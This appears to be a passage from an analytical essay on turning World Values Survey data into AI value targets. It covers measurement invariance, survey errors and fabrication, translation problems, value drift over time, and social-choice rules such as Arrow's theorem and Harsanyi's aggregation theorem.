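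In the 2021 article, Sokolov also applied a method called alignment to three questions about whether free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women are essential to democracy. Alignment starts with a separate model for each country, then searches for the country averages that leave most loadings and intercepts nearly equal and a few very different. The intercepts deviated significantly in 37% to 55% of 60 countries, well above the usual tolerance of 20% to 29%. Yet in simulations based on these estimates, alignment recovered the countries' true averages almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.98, whereas the Bayesian method failed on the same data.

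This is encouraging, but the simulations used the estimated intercepts as the true values, so they show only that alignment works if it has identified the deviations correctly. They can't rule out a habit that shifts all three answers together, as in country D.

### Does an index need a hidden cause?

Welzel and Inglehart responded that these tests don't apply to their kind of index, which is formative rather than reflective. In a reflective index, a hidden cause produces the answers, so the answers should be correlated. A fever, for example, both raises the thermometer reading and causes shivering. In a formative index, the items define the thing measured. A household's wealth, for example, is the total value of its savings, house and car, and that total is correct even if savings and car ownership are uncorrelated. Invariance tests check whether correlations among items are consistent,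 so they suit reflective indexes better than formative ones.

On this view, emancipative values are a sum of answers. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, uses the term "compositional substitutability" for the principle that different answers can stand in for one another if they give two populations similar totals and those totals have the same consequences. Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, therefore propose judging an index mainly by how it relates to outside variables. According to Sokolov, they report that their value measures explain 60% to 80% of the differences between about 100 countries in development, cultural heritage and institutions.

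They also argue that the index describes societies rather than personalities. Choice and voice correlate at 0.22 among individuals but at 0.62 between countries, a difference they attribute to random errors cancelling out in the country averages.

This defence partly succeeds, because some indices really are sums. Sokolov's 2021 article examines an index of three authoritarian misunderstandings of democracy: that religious authorities interpret the laws, that the army takes over from incompetent governments, and that people obey their rulers. Someone who holds one of these beliefs has no particular reason to hold the others. The index failed even the configural test, but Sokolov defends it as formative. A country's average religiosity best predicted its score on the religious item, and political repression best predicted its score on the army item, as we would expect if the answers meant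 what they seem to mean.

Welzel and three co-authors added in 2021 that when nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest answer to a question, this can limit how strongly it correlates with other questions. For example, if 50% of people accept divorce and 5% accept homosexuality, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. A weak correlation may therefore reflect this limit rather than a different understanding of the question.

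Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor-analytic methods for ordered categories can deal with this. Sokolov had already used such a method for the full index, so their argument does little to defend the index. But his Bayesian test of the choice component assumed that answers follow a bell curve, while in most countries they cluster at 1 or have several peaks. Pakistan's loading of 0.01 could therefore be partly an artefact of the scale.

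Meuleman and colleagues' more damaging objection is that validating a measure by its links to outside variables assumes the scores are comparable. The earlier example of two countries in which 70% of people reject the statement about male leaders illustrates the problem. If habitual agreement is more common in undemocratic countries, measured support for equality will correlate with democracy even when real support is the same everywhere. An analyst who expected that correlation would take it as proof that the measure works. A second commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agrees with Welzel that narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but reports this kind of bias in WVS data on choice, the component that had done best.

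The bias is probably real and, for choice at least, moderate. Sokolov simulated 100 countries of 1,000 people each, with two attitudes that correlated at 0.25 among individuals. Small national biases that affected both attitudes raised the correlation between countries to 0.55 on average. Welzel and Inglehart had explained a similar rise, from 0.22 to 0.62, by random error. But the simulation assigned people to countries at random, so the true national averages barely differed and even a tiny bias could outweigh those differences. Real countries differ far more. In Sokolov's test on real data, correcting the choice scores for measurement error changed their correlation with willingness to fight for one's country only from −0.50 to −0.44.

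A total score that predicts an outcome well also doesn't validate each of its components. Across countries, the full index correlates with effective democracy at 0.83, choice alone at 0.81, equality at 0.73, voice at 0.58 and autonomy at 0.57. Voice adds nothing significant once the analysis includes either choice or equality. Choice and equality seem to account for most of the index's predictive power, which a researcher who looked only at the total would miss.

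In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, the sociologist Rudnev (2016) raised a separate objection, calling the formative approach authoritarian because it takes a concept native to one culture and makes it a norm for the others. Welzel replied that by this logic medicine couldn't define health. He is right that a researcher may define a standard and measure how close people come to it. But as Sokolov observes, the result then measures distance from a liberal ideal. It shows how far Pakistanis are from that ideal, but not what they value instead.

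Welzel and Inglehart have shown that a formative index can help predict what societies do even if its items don't correlate with one another. This isn't enough for a value target, because people with the same total score can want different things.

### What each kind of target requires

| Use of the answers | Invariance needed between countries |
|---|---|
| Match the share of people in one country who give each answer | None |
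| Apply a pattern from one country to another, such as how religiosity relates to views on divorce | Metric |
| Rank countries, average them or place them on a map | Scalar |

Most uses of the value maps belong in the last row of the table, because a shift in one country's intercepts changes its distance from the others. Estimating an unsurveyed country's values from its cultural zone has the same weakness.

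Averages over many countries are somewhat more robust than rankings, provided the errors are independent. If the intercepts for 50 equally weighted countries are each typically off by one point, the pooled average will typically be off by about 0.14 points. This advantage disappears if the errors are in the same direction, or if two or three populous countries dominate the average.

A target for one country avoids comparisons between countries, but comparing groups within that country still requires invariance between them. Indian respondents, for example, answer in many languages, so a difference between two regions may come from the translations. Comparisons over time within a country are often safer. Sokolov cites a study of the question on national aims in ten Western European countries from 1976 to 1997. It found that the question's meaning was stable over time in every country except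 Denmark, but differed between countries.

Even within one country, learning to reproduce survey answers wouldn't teach a system what people who answer 4 on the abortion scale would allow in practice. In Nigeria, for example, designers could find out by asking people about concrete cases, such as whether a clinic should tell a 17-year-old where abortion is legal, and checking which scale answers go with which decisions.

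## Faulty data and real change over time

Comparing a country with its own past avoids many of the problems of comparing it with other countries. But a national average can jump between two waves even if nobody's values have changed. Somebody may have made a mistake or cheated, or the survey team may have changed its sample, its questions or its way of interviewing. A system that updated its value target from every new wave would treat such jumps as changes in values.

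### The map of racial tolerance

In May 2013, Max Fisher of the Washington Post published a world map of racial tolerance. WVS interviewers show people a list of groups and ask which ones they wouldn't want as neighbours. Fisher coloured each country by the share who picked people of a different race. Bangladesh (71.7%) and Hong Kong (71.8%) looked like the least tolerant places in the world.

Ashirul Amin checked the Bangladeshi data and noticed that the figure had jumped from 17.3% in 1996 to 71.7% in 2002. He concluded that somebody had swapped "yes" and "no" in the second survey. The Dish's *Racism In The World, Ctd* (2013) quotes his corrected figure of 28.3%. The Daily Star's *Painting the country red* gives 17.7%. This must be a mistake, since 100 − 71.7 is 28.3 and the same article mentions a rise of 11 points between the surveys.

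Hong Kong had the same problem. In *A sorry truth in faulty racism survey*, the columnist Alex Lo gives the correct figure as 26.8% and apologises for an earlier column that had relied on the map to condemn Hong Kong's racism. The sociologist who ran the Hong Kong survey in 2005 learned of the error from the news and asked the WVS to fix it. The Washington Post's *A fascinating map of the world's most and least racially tolerant countries* (2013) now carries a correction, and only Jordan (51.4%) and India (43.5%) remain above 40%. IBTimes UK (2013) also ran a correction, but it referred to "foreign neighbours" although the question was about race. Two economists had used the same question in the study that inspired the map, but according to IFN's *A fascinating map of the world's most and least racially tolerant countries* (2013), their results still stood because they had left out both places.

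The corrected map still combines surveys from different years. Fisher also pointed out that Finns may look less tolerant than Swedes only because Finns answer more honestly.

### Copied and invented interviews

Swapped codes affect everyone's answer to a question, so the result often looks absurd. Fabricated interviews are harder to notice, especially if someone copies a real interview and changes a few answers.

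Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, searched for such copies. For each respondent, their program finds the other respondent in the same survey with the most identical answers. They treated a match on more than 85% of questions as suspicious, and flagged a survey if more than 5% of its respondents had such a match. *Can you trust international surveys* (2016) reports that they examined 1,008 national surveys with over 1.2 million respondents. They flagged nearly one survey in five. *Comment on “Don’t Get Duped”*, a supportive reply, puts the share of flagged surveys at 4% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a quarter elsewhere.

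The 85% threshold came from a simulation. Kuriakose and Robbins generated 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, and no respondent matched another on more than 85% of the questions. In two respected American survey series, fewer than 0.05% of respondents matched another that closely.

Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) at the Pew Research Center objected in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* that the simulation was unrealistic because it appears to have made "yes" and "no" equally likely on every question. Real surveys include many questions on which most people agree. If 90% of people say yes to each of 100 independent questions, two people will give the same answer to a given question with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. About 18% of pairs will then match on more than 85 questions, and almost everyone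 in a sample of 1,000 will have at least one such match.

Simmons and colleagues found the same thing in real data. In four of Pew's own American telephone surveys, which they had little reason to suspect of fraud, between 12% and 39% of respondents had a high match. In a survey about religion, the figure was 39% for Mormons, 33% for atheists and 1% for Jews. In artificial surveys where they let the popularity of answers vary at random, the typical share of high matches fell from 91% with 20 questions to 15% with 60.

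Michael Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that a flag is a reason to investigate, and that 85% isn't a definitive cutoff. The program had already helped one survey project discover that it had published the wrong file, and the Arab Barometer, a survey that Robbins directs, find a small set of fabricated interviews. This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it means that "one in five" isn't an estimate of how many surveys contain fraud. Designers also shouldn't delete everyone with a high match, because in Pew's religion survey that would remove the Mormons with the most typical views and make Mormons look more divided than they are.

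Exact duplicates are much stronger evidence. Slomczynski, Powałko and Krauze (2017), in *Non-unique Records in International Survey Projects*, looked for respondents whose answers to every question were identical to someone else's. For *N* respondents and *k* independent yes-or-no questions with equally likely answers, they approximate the probability of at least one such coincidence as:

*p* ≈ 1 − exp(−*N*² / 2^(*k*+1))

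With 1,330 respondents, their average sample, and only 30 independent questions, this gives less than one in a thousand. Yet 162 of the 1,721 surveys they examined contained duplicates, 5,893 records in all. The WVS had the highest share of affected surveys among the 22 projects, at 36 out of 184, although duplicates made up only 0.77% of its records. Four surveys account for most of them:

| WVS survey | Respondents | Records identical to another | Share |
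|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, fifth wave | 1,500 | 539 | 35.9% |
| South Korea, fifth wave | 1,200 | 354 | 29.5% |
| Mexico, third wave | 2,364 | 537 | 22.7% |
| Japan, first wave | 1,204 | 195 | 16.2% |

The other 32 affected surveys have about 11 such records each. A designer who pools all countries can nearly ignore the problem, but it matters for a target specific to Ethiopia. If most of the 539 Ethiopian records come in pairs, about 270 are surplus copies. Suppose 70% of the copied respondents said yes to some question, compared with 50% of everyone else. The survey result would be 57% instead of 54%. If the originals are fake as well, the error could be larger.

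Duplicate records don't show who was responsible for them. In a Norwegian survey from another project, every duplicated record from the online questionnaire also matched a form returned by post, which looks more like a file-merging mistake than cheating by an interviewer.

Blasius and Thiessen (2015), in *Should we trust survey data?*, treat both careless answers and fabricated interviews as ways people simplify their task. A bored respondent may give the same number for every question in a list, and an interviewer may ask a few questions and fill in the rest. Blasius (2018), in *Fabrication of interview data*, adds that employees at some institutes copy and paste entire interviews. Atlas of Science's *Can we trust survey data?* illustrates Blasius and Thiessen's method with questions about school climate. Nearly every pattern of answers in the United States was unique, but many in Slovenia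 occurred two, three or four times, which the article takes as a sign of fraud. Pew's objection applies here too, because honest respondents are more likely to give identical sets of answers when there are few questions.

Survey teams can catch more cheating while they are still in the field. Tablets can record how long each question took, where the interview happened and short audio samples, and supervisors can call respondents back.

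Online panels, which the Greek team used for part of the eighth WVS wave, have a different weakness, which is that respondents may be fake. According to The Quantum Record's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, a widely publicised 2024 survey that reported rising church attendance in Britain has since been withdrawn, and the case drew attention to bogus respondents and AI-written answers. NORC, an American research organisation, argues that recruiting people from verified home addresses prevents such fraud. NORC has an interest in this argument, but it is plausible, since one person can open many online accounts far more easily than they can live at many addresses.

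### Questions altered in translation

Honest interviewers can also collect false results if they read out the wrong question. According to the WVS, 99% of Vietnamese favoured army rule in 2001, but only a third did a few years later. The sociologist Charles Kurzman, writing for Good Authority, a political science site, traced the first figure to a translation that asked about "the role of the military".

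He found similar problems elsewhere:

| Country | Support for army rule | What the earlier question asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 99%, then about 33% | The role of the military |
| Iran | About 83%, then about 33% | Strong government |
| Albania | About 83%, then about 13% | Having military rules |
| Indonesia | 96%, then 95% | Having clear rules about the armed forces |

In Indonesia, the translated question was still about rules in the next wave, so the result hardly changed. A stable answer therefore doesn't prove that a question is sound. In Jordan, support for army rule rose from 59% to 74% with an accurate translation, and that support is probably real. Kurzman couldn't determine why support in Pakistan fell from 40% in 1997 to 4% in 2001. The wording may have changed, but Pakistanis had also lived through a military coup in 1999.

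People can easily invent explanations for such errors. Before Kurzman's article, Inglehart and Welzel had suggested that the Vietnamese figure needed a special interpretation because the army was a symbol of national liberation. A designer who knew some Vietnamese history might well have accepted this plausible explanation.

Translation also affects questions closer to everyday values. The share of Peruvians who wanted children to learn unselfishness rose from 16% to 50% in five years, after the Spanish wording changed from "thinking of others, altruism" to "solidarity". A learning system would need both questionnaires to interpret this, because the percentages alone don't show whether the rise came from the new wording or from a change in values.

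### Answers given under fear of the state

Someone who opposes the government may tell an interviewer that she trusts it. If she fears being reported, her answer reflects caution more than support.

Such answers carry little information for a learning system. Suppose 98% of a government's supporters and 70% of its opponents say they trust it. If the system initially gives a respondent a 50% chance of being a supporter, hearing "yes" raises this only to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.70), or 58%, while hearing "no" lowers it to 6%. A system that copied the published share would learn that most people support the government.

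Researchers can measure the problem with a list experiment. They show half the sample three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same three plus "I trust the government". If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, about 60% must agree with the fourth statement, although no individual has revealed an opinion on it. In 2019, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in an online survey in China and found support for the regime about 25 percentage points lower than with direct questions. List experiments give imprecise estimates and need large samples, so they can't replace a whole questionnaire.

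Another approach is to compare two surveys of the same population. *We have come a long way and we have a long way* (Glas and Kostenko, 2024) compares 16 WVS surveys with 16 Arab Barometer surveys of the same Arab countries, taken at about the same time. It examines general trust, trust in the police and two attitudes to gender equality. In 17% of the cases tested, the conclusion about what predicts an attitude depended entirely on which survey was used. Neither sample differences nor fraud by interviewers explained the discrepancies, but there were some signs that people had given socially acceptable answers.

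If people are equally afraid of both interviewers, the two surveys will produce the same false answer. Glas and Kostenko acknowledge this, and treat only disagreement between the surveys as evidence about data quality. For questions about an authoritarian state, a designer should probably treat the published level of support as an upper limit.

### Which values have diverged

Real changes in values can also be large. In 2024, Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev published a study of 40 questions that the WVS had asked in all seven waves from 1981 to 2022. They used data from 406,185 respondents in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the national averages in every wave, which grows as countries diverge.

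The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. The seven that diverged most were about homosexuality, euthanasia, children's obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. From the first wave to the last, the spread grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience.

Much of this is a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Average answers in Asia and Africa stayed fairly stable on these questions, while Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive. Australia and Pakistan also moved in opposite directions on obedience:

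| Question | Country | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn obedience | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| Children should learn obedience | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The growth of 141% may be exaggerated, because far fewer countries took part in the first wave than in later ones, and adding countries can widen the spread even if nobody's values change. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Countries were still more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the 2000s and 2010s did not differ significantly. So the divergence seems real, but most of it happened between the 1990s and the 2000s.

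The researchers also removed 20,380 respondents from their data for choosing more than the permitted five qualities for children, which made no difference to the results. The share of people in Hong Kong who chose responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in about two decades, while it fell slightly in Canada. This could be a real shift, but after the Peruvian case, I'd want to see both Chinese questionnaires before concluding that it is.

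In *World Value Drift* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson calls the divergence mildly good news for the diversity of values, because the rest of the world isn't copying the West. But he thinks that elites everywhere are probably closer to the Western trend and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. Designers who accept his view would expect today's gaps to shrink, not persist or grow as they would if the trend of the past 40 years continued.

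### Movement on the map and the price of bread

Some countries have also moved a long way on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Inglehart and Baker found that Russia, Belarus and several other formerly communist countries moved towards survival values in the 1990s, as their economies collapsed. Most rich democracies moved towards self-expression.

A country can move on a map without changing its answers. University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps that show how national cultures* (2026) describes a technique that derives a new map from each survey wave. If analysts also set zero at the average country each time, each country's position depends on the other countries' answers. Suppose a country scores 4 on the abortion scale in two waves while the average country rises from 4 to 4.75. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the first country falls from 0 to −0.5. Published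 maps can also mix data from different years. The World Values Survey's 2020 map, for example, uses data from 2005 to 2020.

Researchers have long disputed whether movement along the horizontal axis reflects values or the economy. One of the axis's indicators comes from the question on national aims. Inglehart classed people who picked free speech and more say in government as postmaterialists, and those who picked order and fighting rising prices as materialists. In the early 1990s, Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt objected that the list of aims includes inflation but not unemployment. Suppose prices stop rising, but a woman's husband loses his job. She used to choose order and prices, and may now choose order and free speech instead. This would move her from materialist to mixed, even if she is just as worried about money as before.

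Clarke and colleagues tested this in the late 1990s with survey experiments in Canada and Germany. When they replaced inflation with unemployment on the list, considerably more people counted as materialists. Inglehart and Paul Abramson replied that short-term economic swings were part of the theory. Younger generations had remained more postmaterialist than older ones through two decades of such swings, so the average level of postmaterialism should rise as they replaced their elders.

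Inflation can't easily explain the gap between generations, since all of them face the same prices. But a designer usually needs the score for a particular year, and here Clarke's objection is strong. Two countries with the same lasting priorities would get different scores if one was surveyed in a year of stable prices and the other during a surge of inflation.

### Three checks on one jump

Suppose the share of people in a country who consider divorce justifiable rises from 30% to 48% in eight years. Three checks can help tell whether the rise comes from an error, a change of method or a real shift in views.

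The first step is to inspect the records and questionnaires, which suggest that an error is unlikely. In both waves, people who accept divorce are also more likely to accept abortion. That correlation would have reversed if someone had swapped the codes for one of the questions. Native speakers confirm that the wording hasn't changed, and removing exact duplicates barely affects the result.

The second check is to compare similar people interviewed in the same way. The earlier team interviewed everyone face to face. The later team randomly assigned half of its 1,200 respondents to a web questionnaire, and 54% of them accepted divorce, compared with 42% of those interviewed in person. People may be franker without an interviewer in the room. The later sample also has too many graduates. They make up 40% of its in-person half, but 20% of both the population and the earlier sample. Among those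 interviewed in person, 54% of graduates and 34% of other people accepted divorce, so weighting graduates at 20% gives a corrected figure of 0.2 × 54 + 0.8 × 34, or 38%.

| Comparison with the earlier 30% | Later figure | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 48% | 18 points |
| In-person interviews only | 42% | 12 points |
| In-person, with the right share of graduates | 38% | 8 points |

The third check is to look for the same change in independent data. Another organisation that kept its method constant found a rise from 31% to 37%. Acceptance also rose among people born before 1980, from 25% to 31%, so the change isn't only due to younger people replacing older ones. The real shift is probably around 8 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. More than half of the published jump came from the change in method.

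The result depends on the team having assigned interview modes at random. If everyone in the later wave had answered online, the team would have needed outside data to tell whether people's opinions had changed or they were answering more frankly. The third check also fails when both organisations' surveys have the same problem, such as frightened respondents.

### What a moving target requires

Because values change, a value target needs a date for each country. "Australian values" is too vague, for example, because Australian support for teaching obedience has fallen by more than half since the first survey. Users can also see from the date when the target has become old, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it.

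The next possibility is an updating rule. A simple one moves the target part of the way towards each new result:

new target = old target + *w* × (new result − old target), with *w* = *c*² / (*c*² + *e*²)

Here *c* is the typical real change between waves, and *e* is the typical survey error. The rule assumes that the old target was accurate. If *c* is 3 points and *e* is 4, then *w* is 9/25, or 0.36. In the divorce example, the target would move from 30% to 36.5%, close to the corrected figure of 38%.

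But ordinary updating handles large data errors badly. With the swapped Bangladeshi data, the same rule would have moved the target from 17.3% to 36.9%, when the true figure was 28.3%. Designers could hold back any change of more than, say, 15 points until someone has checked it. This would delay the system's response to a real upheaval, such as a war or a coup, but I think a few months' delay is usually better than teaching the system that most Bangladeshis reject neighbours of another race.

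An updating rule also follows public opinion whichever way it moves. Some designers might want the system to follow a rise in tolerance but not a fall. They may have good moral reasons, but those reasons don't come from the survey.

The third option is to forecast values, so that the target doesn't lag behind. Max Ghenis used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to test whether language models can do this. He published the results on his own website, apparently without peer review. Across 16 questions, the models' forecasts of 2024 answers from a 2010 starting point were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for a naive baseline. They got the direction of change right in 94% of cases.

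The models' training data includes text written long after 2010, which weakens this result. The models may have recalled much of the change instead of predicting it. Ghenis suggests testing older models whose training ended before the years they have to forecast.

The models also failed to predict a reversal in acceptance of homosexuality, which rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, then fell to 55% in 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted 69% for 2024. Repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error. Ghenis notes that 2024 was a polarised election year and that the survey had changed its interview mode, so the fall may be partly an artefact. The survey moved from mainly face-to-face interviews to mainly web questionnaires in 2021 and used a mixture afterwards, so the 2021 peak is uncertain too.

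Forecasts could still help designers decide which questions to ask again soon, but using forecasts as the target is much harder to defend. As Ghenis argues, predicting that people will come to hold a value doesn't justify imposing it on them now. He proposes forecasts only as one input to democratic deliberation.

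## Combining many people's values into one target

Even if survey answers are accurate, comparable and recent, designers who want a single target need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's answers or rankings into one result. Averages and majority votes are so familiar that people can overlook the need to choose between them.

### Four rules, four winners

Suppose a health service wants to decide what its AI assistant should do when a patient asks about assisted dying. It asks 100 people to rate four policies from 1 to 10. They belong to three groups, and everyone within a group gives the same ratings:

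| Policy | Group 1 (40 people) | Group 2 (35 people) | Group 3 (25 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to discuss it | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| State the law and nothing more | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Refer the patient to a counsellor | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Explain every legal option | 6 | 3 | 10 |

Plurality picks the policy that the most people rate highest. The Borda count converts each person's ratings into a ranking and gives a policy 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last. The median is the middle rating when all 100 ratings are in order, and the mean is the ordinary average.

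| Policy | First places | Borda points | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to discuss it | 40 | 120 | 1 | 4.20 |
| State the law and nothing more | 0 | 200 | 4 | 5.60 |
| Refer the patient to a counsellor | 35 | 170 | 7 | 5.75 |
| Explain every legal option | 25 | 110 | 6 | 5.95 |

Each rule picks a different policy. Plurality picks one that 60 people give the lowest possible rating, because it counts only favourites. The Borda count picks everyone's second choice. The median picks the counsellor, and would still do so if Group 3 hated that policy more. The mean picks the full explanation, although 75 of the 100 people would rather the assistant just stated the law.

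Some rules are also easier to manipulate than others. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example in which three people rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person reports 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median stays at 6 whatever she reports. WVS respondents currently gain nothing by exaggerating, but they might exaggerate if they knew their answers controlled an AI system.

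### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose 50 people answer 1 on the WVS abortion scale and 50 answer 10. The mean is 5.5, and nobody's answer is within four points of it. A midpoint can be a real compromise on how much to spend on a park, but it makes much less sense as a view on abortion. Both sides may think an assistant is wrong if it treats abortion as half justifiable.

When answers cluster at two extremes, the median avoids the empty middle but is unstable. If 51 people answer 1 and 49 answer 10, the median is 1. If two people then switch from 1 to 10, the median jumps to 10, while the mean moves only from 5.41 to 5.59. Designers should look at the full distribution before they summarise it.

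### Equal countries or equal persons

Pooling several countries also requires weights, because WVS sample sizes barely reflect population. For example, 18% of respondents in Australia and 49% in Pakistan support teaching children obedience. Weighting the two countries equally, which is roughly what happens if designers just pool the interviews, gives 33.5%. But weighting each adult equally gives about 45%, because Pakistan has roughly 130 million adults and Australia about 21 million.

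The choice of weights can also reverse a majority. For example, a policy might have the support of 70% of adults in one country with 900 million adults, and 40% in each of nine countries with 10 million adults. Overall support is then 43% if countries are weighted equally and 67% if adults are.

A target meant to represent humanity could weight every person equally, but Seth Baum (2020) notes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that "one individual, one vote" can let a majority override minorities. The United States Senate gives every state two seats to protect small states from this. One compromise is to weight countries by the square root of their population, which would give Australia about 40% of Pakistan's weight.

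Weighting by population also makes the target less precise. If each of the ten countries contributes 1,200 interviews, the large one has 91% of the total weight, so the 12,000 interviews are only about as precise as 1,450 equally weighted ones. Any error in the large country's survey, such as a mistranslated question, carries over almost in full to the target.

### Arrow's theorem

Designers might hope to find a rule that is simply better than the rest. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can have all of a short list of attractive properties. His theorem founded modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The conditions are:

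1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Its result is a complete and consistent ranking. If it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z.
3. If everyone prefers X to Y, the result puts X above Y.
4. The order of X and Y in the result depends only on how people rank those two against each other. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

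With at least three options and a finite number of people, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on each pair of options meets every condition except the second. Suppose three equally large groups rank three national aims:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order | Free speech | Stable prices |
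| 2 | Free speech | Stable prices | Order |
| 3 | Stable prices | Order | Free speech |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, two-thirds of people could prefer order to free speech, two-thirds free speech to stable prices, and two-thirds stable prices to order. A system trained to follow the majority would then have no top priority. If people ranked three options at random, a large population would produce such a cycle about 9% of the time.

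The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking but violates the fourth condition. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which C gets 25 Borda points, B gets 24 and A gets 20. If A drops out, B beats C by 13 votes to 10. The winner therefore depends on whether a losing option is included. When the options come from a questionnaire, the people who write it can influence the result in this way.

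Conitzer and colleagues take the main lesson of Arrow's theorem to be that a rule based on rankings has to relax the fourth condition to avoid giving anyone excessive power. The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad.

### When people disagree along one line

Another way out is to drop the first condition, because real people may not disagree in every possible way. In 1948, Duncan Black showed that majority cycles disappear if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. With an odd number of people, the median person's favourite then beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

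Many WVS questions plausibly fit this pattern. Someone who wants a moderately strict abortion law probably prefers a slightly looser law to a very loose one. For a single question like this, the median has a justification that the mean lacks.

The guarantee doesn't extend to two dimensions. Suppose three people's ideal positions form a triangle on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and each person prefers points closer to their own. Whatever point the designers choose, some other point is closer to two of the three people, so a majority would vote to switch to it. Combining countries on the map can therefore bring back the instability that a single scale avoids.

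### Adding up people's utilities

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so a rule can also avoid it by using how strongly people feel, provided that designers can compare that strength between people. In the three-group cycle, designers could favour order if Group 3 barely cared about its first choice and Group 1 cared a great deal about its own.

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

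- Each person's preferences between risky prospects follow expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences follow it too, using the same probabilities.
- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

From these premises it follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

W = *a*₁U₁ + *a*₂U₂ + … + *a*ₙUₙ

If society also favours any prospect that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

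The second premise is the most contested. Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two equally needy patients, and society is indifferent about who gets it. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to the first patient. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both patients a chance.

Even when people's utilities are comparable, they don't have to be added. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first response higher because its benefits are more evenly spread. Harsanyi's premises rule out multiplication, so anyone who finds it fairer has to reject at least one of them.

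People who accept all three premises still have to find the weights. Doubling every number in one person's utility function describes her preferences just as well, but it doubles her influence on the sum. The theorem doesn't determine which scale to use for each person.

### Does a 1–10 scale make people comparable?

The result in the assisted-dying example depends heavily on taking the ratings literally, as if everyone used the survey's ten numbers in the same way. Group 1's ratings run only from 6 to 9, while Group 3's run from 1 to 10. People in Group 1 may care less about the choice, or they may just dislike giving low numbers.

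If Group 1 does care less, the original means are appropriate and the full explanation ranks first. If everyone cares equally, designers should rescale each person's ratings so that their least favourite policy gets 0 and their favourite gets 1. The means are then 0.53 for stating the law, 0.51 for the counsellor, 0.40 for declining and 0.37 for the full explanation, which drops from first to last. Designers can't tell from the ratings which calculation is right.

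Anchoring vignettes could help detect respondents who habitually give high numbers. But most WVS questions don't measure how much an issue matters to the respondent. A man who has hardly thought about abortion and a woman who needs one may both answer 10, because the scale measures how justifiable they find abortion and not what they would lose under a ban.

Some people also refuse to trade off certain values at all. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. Taken literally, these views imply infinitely strong preferences in opposite directions. A ten-point scale resolves the conflict by capping both preferences at 10, which misrepresents what each person believes.

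A 1–10 scale therefore doesn't make people's answers comparable in the way a utilitarian sum requires. Designers can still add up the answers, but this assumes that equal numbers deserve equal weight. That assumption is defensible as a principle of fairness, much like giving everyone one vote, whether or not equal numbers reflect equally strong feelings.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

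So far, each example has involved a single decision. A target built from a whole questionnaire has to combine answers to many questions, some of which are logically linked. Suppose three equally large groups answer the following:

| Group | Is assisted dying ever justifiable? | If it is, should the assistant explain how to get it? | Should the assistant explain how to get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
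| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that when questions are linked in this way, no rule that treats all people equally and all questions alike can give complete and consistent answers for every set of consistent individual opinions.

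If designers follow the majority on the two premises, the assistant explains how to get an assisted death, but it doesn't if they follow the majority on the conclusion. A target based on the premises provides reasons for the assistant's decisions, though here it overrides what two-thirds of people want the assistant to do.

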